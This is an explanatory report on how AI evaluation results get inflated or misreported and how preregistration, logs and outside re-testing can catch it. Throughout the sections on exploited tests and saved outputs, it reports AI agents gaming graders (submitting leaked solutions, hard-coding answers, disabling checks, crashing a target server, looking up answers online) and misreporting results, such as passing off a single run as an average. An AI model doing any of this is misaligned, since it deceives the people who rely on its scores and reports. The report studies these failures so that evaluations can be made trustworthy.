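| Exists in the files, but belongs to a different experiment, metric or run | 47 |
| Not in the files | 6 |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 were real results that an agent had mislabeled. Adjusted for how the researchers drew the sample, the share was 81%. In some cases an agent presented the score of a single run as an average of several, or credited its new method with the baseline's score. The other six numbers were missing from the saved results, but the agents might still have computed them.

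These errors can make a failure look like a success, but the labels do not record whether each one favored the agent. The study therefore shows that agents lose track of their results, but not that they loosen their criteria.

### Exploited tests

An agent that exploits a faulty test meets the criterion as written. Fei and colleagues describe a task in which an agent had to learn the solution to an equation from data. The task's documentation happened to state the exact solution, and the agent submitted it without using the data. In another case, the task called for a search, but the agent submitted a program that returned a stored answer when the grader ran it. Both submissions would pass an automatic check of the score.

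This behaviour depends on having a score to exploit. In the Into the Unknown papers, where agents chose their own research direction, the judge found hard-coded values in only 1% of the relevant checks, but mismatches between the paper and the code in 52%. A fixed metric therefore makes the criterion harder to loosen, but also gives agents a target to game. METR faced the same problem when it had to decide how to count GPT-5.6 Sol's rule-breaking attempts.

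### Automatic verification gates

A verification gate is a program that blocks a claim of success until it finds the required evidence. *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (Chen, 2025) tested one on eight small machine-learning tasks. Without the gate, an agent claimed success on all eight tasks, but the checking program could verify none of the claims.

The program counted a result as "verified" if MLflow, a system for recording experiments, contained a run with the claimed ID, a status of "finished" and the required files. It checked scores only if the task's criteria included them, so a worthless result could pass. The agent without the gate did not have to record anything in MLflow, so its zero out of eight shows that the expected records were missing, not that the results were false.

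Chen also compared two versions of the gate. One checked the evidence after each run. Chen gives its rate of false claims as 25%, or two tasks in eight, but in both cases the gate had caught the problem and blocked the claim. The other version also checked the success criteria before the run, and its rate was 0%. This earlier check mainly prevented wasted runs. It also blocked a task that the simpler version had completed, because the agent had left a placeholder in the criteria. The full system took 26 minutes for the eight tasks, compared with 24 without any gate.

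Each system attempted each task once. Chen argues that one attempt is enough because a record either exists or doesn't, but an agent may log its work in one run and not in the next.

If a run's score falls outside the agreed range, the system can send the task back for "contract refinement", which means revising the success criteria. This could defeat the purpose of the gate, because a revision that widens the range to fit the score would loosen the criteria after the result is known, and the gate would then approve the run. To prevent this, the gate would have to keep the original criteria where the agent can't edit them and report the first verdict alongside any later one.

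### Verdicts and data outside the agent's control

*MMPostTrainBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents no part in judging their final results. Six agents had up to 24 hours per attempt to improve a model that handles images, sound and video. They could see practice scores while they worked. At the end, the system froze the submitted model, and a separate program scored it on hidden tests. The average result was worse than the starting model's in 25 of 48 combinations of agent and task.

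Because the tests were hidden, the agents also could not use final scores to choose which model to submit. The submitted model scored up to 5.38 points below the best one the agent had produced. With access to the final scores, an agent could have gained those points by submitting its best model, although part of the gain would have been luck.

Testing on fresh data can show how much of an agent's improvement is specific to the data it worked with. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, the agents' gains shrank by two thirds on data from a later year. Some of that drop may reflect differences between the years.

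### Complete logs and traceable claims

A hidden test protects the score from tampering, but the agent can still misdescribe the result in its paper, so a reviewer also needs the agent's logs. These are often unavailable. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 research systems and found that code had been released for 83% of them, but the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run had been released for only 38%.

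Luo and colleagues measured how much logs and code help an AI auditor find four kinds of flaw in a set of projects, half of which had the flaw in question. The auditor was right 51% of the time with the paper alone, which is about chance, and 74% of the time with the logs and code as well. When the flaw was selecting the best run, the share of cases it caught rose from 32% to 67%.

Even with the logs, the auditor wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. If 100 of 1,000 projects were flawed, it would catch about 78 of them and wrongly flag 270 sound ones, so a flag should prompt a closer look instead of a rejection.

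Checking agents' claims against logged results can show that much of their reported progress isn't real. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) analysed 119 runs on 12 tasks and counted only evidence from actions the agent had carried out. By that standard, 16% to 29% of the improvements that agents claimed were real.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that links individual numbers in a paper to stored results. It first finds every entry in the result files that matches the number after rounding, then compares the words around the number with the labels on each entry. It repeats the comparison with ten slightly different numbers as decoys, and certifies the real number only if its match is close enough and better than every decoy's.

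Human annotators agreed with 78 of the 85 numbers the program certified (92%). The comparison of words matters most, because a simpler check for whether a number appears anywhere in the files accepts 87% to 95% of the unsupported ones. The program certifies only about 23% of results, and most of the rest are correct, so a person has to check them.

### AI reviewers that pass weak work

Alfaqeeh and colleagues had another AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, check the remaining numbers. It recognised 95% of the correct ones but also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones (36%), while their program accepted seven. The two work better together. Among numbers that the researchers had not used to tune the program, both accepted 52, of which 51 were correct.

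Verdicts on whole papers depend heavily on the reviewer. The benchmark's official judge, GPT-6 Astra, passed six of a sample of 30 papers on integrity. Claude Opus 5.5, with the same marking guide but different software around it, passed 12, including seven that the official judge had failed. Each judge was highly consistent when it marked the same paper again, so random variation does not explain the gap. A developer who chose between these judges after seeing their verdicts could double the pass rate without changing the papers.

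## Fixing the criterion before the results

A developer that has to name its AI judge beforehand can't switch to a more lenient one after seeing the verdicts. Preregistration applies the same restriction to the whole success criterion. The evaluator records the criterion and the planned analysis, with a date, before the results exist. The threshold may still be too low or the tasks badly chosen, but readers can compare the report with the original criterion. Critics of the PACE trial had an original criterion to compare with, but readers of Anthropic's staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6 didn't.

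### What a registration contains

A registration needs an entry for each of the six parts of the criterion, because the evaluator can still adjust any part that it leaves open. It also needs rules for leaving tasks out, an account of what the evaluator has already seen, and the sentence that the evaluator will publish if the system fails. Here is an invented registration for the company with the program-repair model:

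| Entry | Text |
|---|---|
| System | Model R2, version 2.1, with scaffold version 4.0 |
| Task set | The 100 faulty programs that the customer chose and holds. The hash of the task file is attached. |
| Grader | Version 1.3 of the automated tests. A repair counts only if every test passes. |
| Attempts | One per program. We will run the whole test once. |
| Test conditions | A code editor, one hour per program, no internet |
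| Metric | Programs repaired, divided by 100 |
| Threshold | 80% |
| Exclusions | If our computer crashes before the model starts on a program, we will repeat that attempt. Refusals and timeouts count as failures. If the customer finds a faulty program without knowing how R2 did on it, we will name the program and give the score with it counted both ways. |
| Earlier contact | R2 repaired 33 of 40 practice programs. None of them is in the test, and we have run no model on the test programs. |
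| Changes | We will date every change and deposit it before we run the programs it affects. After any later change, we will report both verdicts. |
| If R2 fails | "R2 repaired [number] of 100 programs and missed the agreed threshold of 80." We will publish this within 30 days, on the page where we would have announced a pass. |

Exclusion rules need particular care because an evaluator with a disappointing score has a reason to look for tasks or systems to drop. *Mandarin Wh-Indefinites Follow Nonveridicality in Multilingual LLMs, Unlike English any* (2026), a study of how language models handle Mandarin question words, required each model to pass a measurement check. Models that failed appear in the report but do not count towards the verdict. For the main hypothesis to hold, at least 75% of the remaining models had to show the predicted pattern, including at least one from outside the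 Qwen and Llama families.

A registration should also distinguish a fault in running the experiment from a result that fails to support the hypothesis. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM* (2026), which tested how the format of a written theory affects the program that a model builds from it, treated these as different outcomes. Researchers who have defined such faults in advance will find it harder to explain away a bad result as a technical problem.

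Finally, readers should be able to tell whether the system could realistically fail the criterion. Suppose a developer registers "no harmful answers in 520 prompts". Kaur calculates that a model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 would still have a 59% chance of meeting this criterion (0.999^520), and that a tester would need 2,995 prompts to bring that chance below 5%.

### Timestamps and hashes

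Evaluators can use a cryptographic hash to show that nobody has altered a registration, just as they can for saved outputs. The widely used SHA-256 function turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters, and changing a single comma produces a different string. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash. An evaluator can therefore publish the hash before a test and keep the registration private until afterwards. Once the registration is released, anyone can compute its hash and check that it matches the published one.

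If the private file is very short, outsiders may be able to guess it. Someone who suspects it contains only a whole-number threshold from 1 to 100 can hash all 100 possibilities and look for a match. Adding a long random string to the file before hashing prevents this.

A hash contains no date, so the date has to come from somebody without a stake in the result. Li (2026), in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, used the Open Science Framework (OSF), a public registry that recorded the time as 1 October 2026 at 00:36 UTC. Xun (2026), in *LOCATED BUT NOT RELEASABLE*, describes hashes in the project's own log but no outside timestamp, so readers have to trust the log's dates. Xun also used MD5, an older hash function for which people have long been able to make two different files with the same hash. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*,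 identified their registration by a git commit, a saved version of a set of files. The author's own computer supplies a commit's date, so the date is convincing only if the author also sent the commit to an outside server at the time.

Even a perfect timestamp shows only that a file existed by a certain date. The evaluator may have run the test privately the week before and registered a threshold it knew the system would meet. Or it may have deposited five registrations, with thresholds of 60, 65, 70, 75 and 80, and revealed only the one with the highest threshold the system reached.

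Unreported failures cause the same problem even when every registration is honest. If a company registers ten tests, each with a 1.6% chance of a false pass, and publishes only the passes, the chance of at least one false pass is about 15%. A public registry that lists every entry makes discarded registrations visible. Private trial runs are harder to rule out, and the best protection is to use tasks the evaluator could not have obtained earlier.

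When researchers have seen part of the test data, readers depend on them to disclose it. Li, whose model reads reports of clinical trials, disclosed seeing how many test examples had each answer and reading the titles of the test articles, but not seeing the answer to any particular example. This probably did little to help the model, and readers can judge that for themselves.

### What AI developers and researchers do

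In a study first posted in March 2026, Gringras calls preregistration "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. This is a judgement rather than a count, but it fits the safety decisions on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex fairly well. The exception is the biology trial for which Anthropic registered a warning rule.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for how developers should report tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It has 28 criteria, written after consulting 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. For partial credit on one criterion, a developer must state what results or other evidence could have significantly changed its conclusion. For full credit, it must also state whether it had preregistered that interpretation, either publicly or with a credible third party. The developer may change the interpretation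 later if it discloses the change.

Under STREAM's wording, a developer could earn full credit by admitting that it had preregistered nothing, because STREAM grades only the reporting of an evaluation. Even meeting the minimum would be an improvement, though, because the developer would have to describe a result that would have led to the opposite verdict.

McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical developer that files its rule with two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The developer will raise the model's risk level if at least three of five conditions hold. The conditions include the model beating the average human expert on two or more benchmarks, and more than half of an expert panel calling for stronger safeguards. The rule allows for expert judgement but sets in advance how many experts it takes to change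 the outcome.

Several research papers from 2026 registered criteria and reported missing them. Xun tried to make a very small language model use information about cause and effect that it held but did not use in its answers. A detector was meant to switch on the intervention when the model needed it. The system missed three of five registered criteria. One required the model's remaining pull towards the wrong answer to be at most 0.08, but it was 0.382. The detector had not switched on for any of the 2,400 answers that needed it.

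Xun then registered an amendment that removed the detector but kept the threshold of 0.08. The new result was 0.264, so the system failed again. Xun published the sentence written in advance for that outcome and, as the amendment required, did not start a planned follow-up experiment. Registration did not prevent Xun from misreading the data, however. Xun had at first concluded that the intervention disturbed the model without helping it, but the intervention had never run. The log contains both the mistake and the correction.

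*Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* (2026), which studies errors in the intermediate results that a model stores while it works, numbers its successive registrations. In the third, 3 of 21 criteria failed, including one that missed by 0.01 and could easily have been rounded to a pass. In the fourth, 7 of 17 failed. The paper acknowledges that some thresholds in the third registration came from earlier results, so meeting them confirms effects the researchers had already seen.

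The trial of written theories required all 27 of its criteria to pass and reported "not supported" at both stages. The report was honest, but the rule was very strict. Even if an effect were real and each criterion had an independent 95% chance of passing, all 27 would pass only about 25% of the time (0.95^27). Researchers who commit to a rule this strict can't loosen it later, but they may learn little from a failure.

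These studies are small, and none of them decided whether a company could release a model. They are useful examples of how to write a registration and report a failure, but they can't show how often researchers do so or whether registration makes AI evaluations more accurate.

### Deviation logs

Few evaluators follow a plan exactly. A deviation log lists what they planned, what they did instead, and ideally how the difference affected the result.

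Gringras's log has nine entries. One records a configuration error that cut the output limit for models with scaffolds from the planned 2,048 tokens to 1,024. Another records that a sixth model was added before Gringras could see which condition each result came from. A third covers a gap in the registration, which did not specify whether the main analysis should use short or long versions of the prompts. Four more are labelled "resolved" because the final study follows the original plan. Gringras also reports the predictions that failed. Of the four about individual benchmarks, the data supported one.

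A log may not cover everything. Gringras registered a fresh sample of tasks for a follow-up experiment, but all 600 tasks also appear in the main study, and Gringras did not run the planned statistical tests. The paper reports this in its text but not in the log, which covers only the main registration.

*IatroBench* (2026), which tests whether models leave out important medical information, lists each registered analysis beside the one the researchers ran. The plan for one hypothesis was to exclude empty answers, but the researchers scored GPT-5.2's empty answers as harmful omissions. They also report the result under the original rule, which supports the hypothesis for five of six models but not for GPT-5.2 (P = 0.08). The table includes both results, so readers can compare them without re-scoring the answers. The researchers also admit in the log that they skipped a registered check of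 one AI grader against physicians.

Li, Fan and Zhuang propose a similar record for faults in the test itself. For each fault, the evaluator records how it was found, which results it affected, what readers would have seen and believed, how much the repair changed the numbers, and whether an earlier repair caused the fault. In their own project, a repair introduced a grading bug that still produced plausible scores. They labelled every analysis done after they found the bug as exploratory, meaning that it can suggest a finding but not confirm one.

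They had planned to have people check whether their measure captured what its name implied, and their registration required them to give it a more modest name if they dropped that check. They did drop it, so they had to rename the measure, and they withdrew the claims that depended on the check.

### The COMPare project

Medicine has required registration for much longer than AI researchers have discussed it, and the results have been discouraging. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked every trial published in five leading medical journals between 19 October and 30 November 2015. They compared the outcomes in each report with those in a pre-trial protocol or, if they could not find one, in the public registry. When they found an undeclared discrepancy, they sent the journal a letter for publication.

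Goldacre and colleagues judged the reports by CONSORT, a set of guidelines for reporting trials. CONSORT allows researchers to change an outcome after a trial has begun if they declare and explain the change in their report, so the team counted declared changes as correct reporting.

| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes reported correctly | Secondary outcomes reported correctly | Letters sent | Letters published |
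|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* (*NEJM*) | 22 | 27 of 28 | 190 of 404 | 20 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 24 of 34 | 141 of 218 | 20 | 16 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 18 of 22 | 78 of 111 | 11 | 0 |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 4 of 9 | 15 of 49 | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 1 of 4 | 26 of 36 | 2 | 2 |
| All five | 67 | 74 of 97 (76%) | 450 of 818 (55%) | 58 | 23 |

The reports also contained 365 new outcomes that their authors had not declared as new, an average of 5.4 per trial. *The Lancet* took an average of 150 days to publish a letter.

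A discrepancy was found in 58 of the 67 trials (87%), but this does not mean that 87% reached a false conclusion. Many of the discrepancies concerned secondary outcomes, and the project did not judge whether a change favoured the treatment. More worryingly, 13 trials (19%) left out at least one registered primary outcome altogether. One trial contributed 21 undeclared outcomes because it measured symptoms at several unregistered times, and its authors objected that counting this way exaggerates the problem. Their objection to the total is reasonable, but researchers who can choose among several time points after seeing the data have extra chances of a good result.

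The editors gave reasons for not acting. *NEJM* argued that interested readers could compare the documents themselves, which took the project one to seven hours per trial. *NEJM* and *JAMA* both blamed missing outcomes on a lack of space, though reports in both journals had added new outcomes. *JAMA* regarded errors in registry entries as mainly the responsibility of the people who run the registries. *NEJM* denied that it had ever required authors to comply with CONSORT, although CONSORT listed the journal as an endorser.

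The editors of *Annals* argued that planned outcomes can turn out to be poor ones, and that pre-specification is "not an altar at which to worship". But CONSORT already allows researchers to replace a poor outcome if they declare it, and *Annals* reports had declared only 6% of their new outcomes. The editors had a stronger case when they complained that registry entries can be vague or out of date. For one trial, the project found three different sets of outcomes, in two registries and a protocol, all from about the same time, which would let a researcher pick whichever set fit the results.

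In a companion paper, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) analysed the replies from trial authors. Twenty teams answered the 23 published letters, and nearly all of the replies contained statements that Goldacre's group considered wrong or problematic. Some trial authors stressed how hard trials are to run or asked readers to trust them, and others promised to publish the missing outcomes later. Goldacre's group was assessing replies to its own criticism, so its judgments deserve some caution, but it published the correspondence and its data. It knew of two errors among the 756 discrepancies it had recorded.

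One team that changed its outcomes argued that it had done so before anyone saw which patients had received which treatment. If so, it did not loosen its criteria after seeing the results. The report should still have declared the change, because readers who see only that the outcomes differ from the original plan can't tell whether they were changed to suit the results.

These trials had registrations or protocols, and the journals had made public commitments, yet most reports contained undisclosed departures from the plan. Registration made the discrepancies detectable, but finding them still took hours, and editors decided whether readers would learn about them. When an AI developer registers its criteria and then publishes the results on its own website, anyone who finds a discrepancy has no editor to ask to publish it.

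### Criteria that change once people see outputs

Some researchers doubt that anyone can write a complete criterion in advance. Shankar and colleagues (2024) described "criteria drift", in which people who grade a model's outputs revise their idea of a good answer as they go and think of some criteria only after seeing a particular output. Gringras ran into a related problem after registering 500 questions as a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The questions turned out to test factual knowledge about AI, so following the original plan would have meant reporting a safety result from questions that had nothing to do with safety. Gringras registered new questions in an addendum and kept the old ones as a comparison.

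The International Network recommends refining the marking guide on separate practice tasks. This answers part of this objection, but only if evaluators keep the practice tasks separate from the test tasks. *IatroBench* had registered that its main analyses would exclude data from pilot runs, but 540 of the 785 scores from one of its graders came from a pilot. *IatroBench* discloses this in its deviation log.

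Practice tasks won't reveal every kind of answer, so evaluators will sometimes find answers in the real test that their guide does not cover. They can then report separate verdicts under the frozen guide and a revised one.

### Models that change faster than protocols

A clinical trial tests the same drug for years, but an AI company may replace a model within months, so a registration that takes months to approve would be useless for AI evaluations. The model can even change during a test. Gringras had to discard 2,000 answers to the sycophancy questions because they came from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of the intended Gemini 3 Pro.

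Dated amendments are faster. Li had registered four criteria for one version of a model and used an amendment to commit to the same four for the version that was eventually released. Both versions met all four, but they were tested on the same articles, so the second test was less fresh than the first.

An amendment protects against loosening a criterion after the fact only if the evaluator makes it before seeing the data it affects. Xun's amendment met this condition, although the earlier failure had prompted it, and it did not change the threshold. If it had raised the limit from 0.08 to 0.30, the second result of 0.264 would have passed, even though the amendment would still have come before that result. Readers therefore need to know what an amendment changed and which results the evaluator had already seen.

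### Criteria that developers can train towards

Publishing a criterion early gives developers time to train for it, which is a risk if they learn the tasks as well as the threshold. A developer who knows which 100 programs a model must repair can train it on those programs, but knowing only that the threshold is 80% doesn't help. In a rule-out test, a developer could even train a model to do badly on the dangerous tasks the developer expects the test to include. Evaluators can therefore publish the metric and threshold and keep the tasks secret.

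A third party can hold any part of an evaluation that must stay secret. Kaur proposes that independent bodies keep test sets under controlled access, and STREAM allows developers to deposit their criterion with a credible third party instead of registering it publicly. After the test, the third party can confirm that the developer applied the deposited criterion, without revealing tasks that would help someone make a weapon.

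A developer that deposits a sealed registration can still train towards tasks it wrote itself. To prevent this, the third party has to choose the tasks and keep them from the developer until the test. The third party should also publish how many registrations each developer has deposited, because the secrecy that protects the tasks can hide discarded registrations too.

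## What independent checks cover and what they find

A third party that holds a developer's sealed criterion can confirm that the developer applied it, but still trusts the developer's scores. Other independent checks examine the scores or the reasoning based on them.

| Check | What the checker needs | Loosening it can catch | Loosening it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the report | The report, earlier versions of it and any registration | Moved thresholds, omitted tasks and mismatched versions, if the documents show them | Anything the developer left out |
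| Re-scoring saved outputs | The output for each task, the original criterion and the grader | Changed graders, metrics and thresholds | Discarded runs, unusual test conditions, and cheating that the grader accepts |
| Re-running the system | The same model version, tasks and settings | Selection of the best run, and results that depend on undisclosed settings | Moved thresholds, and faults in the test that affect every run |
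| Testing on private tasks | Access to the model, and tasks the developer has never seen | Models or settings tuned to the public tasks | Whether the system met the original criterion, since the tasks are new |
| Reviewing the argument from results to verdict | Internal evidence, and permission to publish | Replaced evidence, reinterpreted wording and questions that could produce only one answer | False raw results, and evidence the developer withholds |

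A time-consuming check does not make a quick one unnecessary. Spending a week re-running a model can confirm the published score, but it doesn't show whether the company lowered its threshold. A reader could find that out in minutes by comparing an old copy of the company's web page with the current one.

### Reading the report

Reading reported results needs no cooperation from the developer and can at least establish who measured what. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for displaying benchmark results, labels a score "first-party only" if every report of it comes from the model's developer. A second label marks scores with more than one report, though as its formula is written, two reports from the same developer would get this label. Neither label shows whether the scores agree or whether the testers used the same conditions.

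Readers can check little if the developer describes its test too briefly. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that the system card for GPT-6 Astra gives "barely any details" about OpenAI's internal test of false statements, not even the number of items. Astra's published rate on that test went from 4.2% to 2% and back within a day, and readers can't judge whether chance explains the change without knowing how many items the test had. With 500 items, a change of that size would be near the limit of what chance ordinarily produces between two runs, while with 10,000, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

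### Saved outputs and cheating

Re-scoring isolates the effect of a changed criterion, as it did for the PACE trial, but it can't reveal discarded runs or cheating that the grader accepted. Finding cheating requires reading the transcripts, which record how the model reached each answer. Hamin and Edelman describe how the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), used an AI tool to search its own old transcripts. The search found two kinds of cheating. In "solution contamination", a model finds information that gives away the answer, for example by looking up a walkthrough of a hacking challenge online. In "grader gaming", it exploits a gap in the automatic scoring, for example by disabling the checks in a program it was supposed to repair.

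Successful cheating was rare on two public benchmarks, accounting for at least 0.3% of attempts on the hacking test Cybench and about the same share on SWE-bench Verified. The rate was at least 4.8% on an internal CAISI test, because models crashed the target server instead of exploiting a particular software flaw as required. A cheating rate of 0.3% would hardly affect a comparison between two models, but 4.8% is larger than many of the leads that companies advertise.

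CAISI counts an attempt as cheating if it defeats the purpose of the test, even if the model broke no explicit rule. NIST's *Background* explains that the validity of a measurement depends on the evaluator's intent, not the model's. It also cites the testing company Scale AI, which found models looking up benchmark answers online. When Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks, the models' performance fell by about 15%.

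Re-running a faulty test does not solve this problem, because the model can cheat again. The developer's score and the outside evaluator's might then be close to each other but both too high. CAISI therefore recommends reading transcripts as a routine part of testing. It adds in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* that reading them also reveals more basic faults in tools and tasks.

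### Comparisons of published and outside scores

When outsiders re-run a test, they often get nearly the same score as the developer. Epoch AI compared published scores with its own on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. For each of eight developers, it used the best model it had tested.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
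| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

Mistral had not published a score, so its row uses an outside tester's figure that the company endorsed. None of the differences is statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic over-estimation is rare.

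However, the comparison could easily have missed small exaggerations. Epoch AI's scores have standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points, so a single developer would have had to overstate its score by about 4 to 6 points for the difference to be statistically significant. The seven developer-reported scores averaged 1.1 points higher than Epoch AI's. If the errors are independent, that average is compatible with anything from no exaggeration to an average exaggeration of about 3 points.

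A larger comparison, *Close, But How Close?* (Donahue, 2026), found a bigger gap. It compared 194 pairs of scores, each from a developer and an outside tester for the same model on the same benchmark. The developers' scores were on average 5.0 points higher. SPAR, the research fellowship that supported the project, gives a 95% confidence interval of 3.51 to 6.55 points and reports no significant difference between American and Chinese developers. The project's account of its method, *How We Built This*, gives an example pair whose scores differ by 0.2 points and calls this typical of the average, which is inconsistent with an average of 5.0.

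Part of the gap that Donahue describes as over-reporting may come from differences in test conditions. The project checked whether the two scores in each pair came from the same kind of test. Where the documents did not describe the conditions, an AI model made that judgment, and it could hardly detect an undisclosed scaffold. Only 15 benchmarks had enough scores from both sides. The project's own audit lists 27 problems with its method, including a bias towards model versions that reason at length.

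Epoch AI and Donahue could both be right. A model needs no scaffold to answer a multiple-choice question, so GPQA gives developers fewer choices to exploit than a test of agents does. An average over many pairs can also reveal inflation too small to detect in one model. Suppose a developer runs every test five times and publishes the best score. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the published score will on average be about 1.7 points above the mean. Epoch AI's comparison would not detect that difference in any single model, but an average over 194 pairs probably would.

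### The reproduction of gpt-oss-20b

Two scores can also differ because the outsider's score is too low. In August 2025, OpenAI released two models that anyone can download and run. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives 62.4% on SWE-bench Verified for the larger model and 60.7% for the smaller. The larger model scored 26% on the benchmark's public leaderboard, so a reader could reasonably have suspected OpenAI of more than doubling the true figure.

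Mavrin (2026), in *In harmony with gpt-oss*, found a more innocent explanation. OpenAI had not disclosed its scaffold or most of the tools the models used. In the leaderboard's logs, the larger model had tried 860 times to call a file-editing tool that its scaffold did not contain. Mavrin inferred that this was a habit from training. To look for more such habits in the smaller model, Mavrin gave it fragments of reasoning from earlier logs, with no tools defined, and recorded which tools it tried to call. Mavrin then built a scaffold that supplied those tools and used the message format the model had been trained on.

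With this scaffold, the smaller model scored 60.4% at its high reasoning setting, against the published 60.7%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 56.2% to 64.8%. At the medium setting it scored 53.3%, against the published 53.2%. On a 2025 school mathematics contest it scored 91.7%, against 90.4%.

This is good evidence that OpenAI's figures are real, with some reservations. Mavrin knew the published scores and could have kept adjusting the scaffold until the results matched, although matching three scores is harder than matching one. At the high setting, Mavrin also restarted attempts that ran out of space until the model finished, which is a little more generous than allowing one attempt. Mavrin tested only the smaller model, so the explanation for the larger model's 26% is an inference.

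The 26% figure is still useful to a buyer who plans to use the larger model with a general-purpose scaffold. The disagreement is about test conditions. OpenAI could have prevented most of the confusion by publishing its scaffold with the scores.

### o3 on FrontierMath

A well-known mismatch between a developer's score and an outside tester's involves FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems built by Epoch AI. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 could solve more than 25% of them, while the next-best model solved about 2%. Epoch AI tested o3 after the model's public release in April 2025 and found that it solved about 10%.

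BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* reports several differences between the two tests. OpenAI's announced score was for a prerelease version of o3, run with what the company called "aggressive" computing settings. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had also tested the prerelease version, said every version OpenAI later sold was smaller. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might also have used a more powerful scaffold or a different set of questions, since an early edition had 180 problems and Epoch AI used 290. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, likewise says that changes in both the model and the test may explain the gap, and advises readers to check version numbers.

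The change of questions can't explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 solved. If the 290 problems included those 180, and the public o3 had solved the same 45 and none of the others, it would have scored 15.5%. It solved only about 29, or 10%. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the model and its computing budget. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the released o3 did significantly worse on ARC Prize's tests than the preview version had, which supports this explanation.

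OpenAI's December results also included a lower score, which matched what Epoch AI later found. But the company promoted a higher score that customers could not reproduce with the product they bought.

Epoch AI could only guess at the causes because OpenAI had not fully described its method. According to *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, Epoch AI had the same difficulty with the smaller model o3-mini, about which it wrote, "We lack full insight into their methods".

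### Different conditions rather than false numbers

In these comparisons, outside testers seldom found that a developer could not have obtained its reported score. More often, they found that they and the developer had tested different versions of a model, or the same model under different conditions. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* argues that each stage of a test involves so many choices that any two scores are hard to compare.

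In a worse case, Meta faced reports in 2025 that it had boosted the scores of its Llama 4 model by testing an internal version, which it denied. Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results, according to Forlini. Llama 4 Maverick also has the largest gap in Epoch AI's comparison, but a gap of 2.8 points on one benchmark would not have been enough to show that anything was wrong.

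A score can mislead even when the developer really measured it. Knowing that OpenAI had measured the 25% did not help a customer who bought o3 because of that score. A mismatch between two scores shows that conditions differed, but not when the developer chose them. OpenAI may have planned to use its highest computing budget from the start, or it may have tried several budgets and announced the best result. An outsider would need a dated plan or a complete record of runs to know which happened.

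### Private tasks and restricted access

Testing a model on private tasks can show whether its high score depends on familiarity with the public ones. The outside evaluator has to test several models, because the private tasks may be harder. Suppose one model scores 80% on the public tasks and 60% on the private ones, while other models lose an average of 5 points. The extra loss of 15 points suggests that the developer tuned the model or its settings to the public tasks.

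The tasks have to stay private, but outside testers of a commercial model usually send them to the developer's computers. Anthropic required all users of Claude Fable 5 to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, ARC Prize declined to run its private test under this condition, and some other testers withheld their questions.

Testers who went ahead had trouble telling which model they were testing, because Anthropic's filters sent some requests to a fallback model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's coding software recorded this switch only in a separate log entry, so a tester who read just the answers would have attributed Opus 4.8's work to Fable 5. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks. It passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, and the pass rate for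 tasks the filters diverted was 17.6%.

The treatment of refused questions affected Fable 5's score most on GPQA Diamond. Vals AI measured 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered those questions, which put Fable 5 in second place. Fable 5 scored 55.56% and ranked 94th when Vals AI counted refusals as failures. On Vals AI's overall index, which has few flagged questions, the choice changed the score by only 0.22 points.

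These restrictions matter even more for rule-out tests. Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all questions about biology and cybersecurity. An outsider who tested the public version for dangerous knowledge would therefore have recorded a very low score because of the filters, whatever the model's actual abilities. The outsider would need special access from Anthropic to measure what the model could do if someone got past the filters. Anthropic can also adjust the filters at any time, so a second test of the same model may not measure the same thing.

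### Reviewing the argument

A reviewer who wants to check the reasoning behind a safety verdict needs documents that only the developer has. For its review of Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR saw the staff survey questions, part of an internal review, and five passages missing from the public version of an earlier report. It also received answers to more than two dozen questions. This access let METR find the missing answer in the survey, which nobody could have found by re-running the model.

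In return, METR signed a nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic could remove sensitive information from the review, and METR could tell readers if it did, but Anthropic removed nothing. Because the arrangement was a pilot, Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication, which METR hopes to exclude from future agreements.

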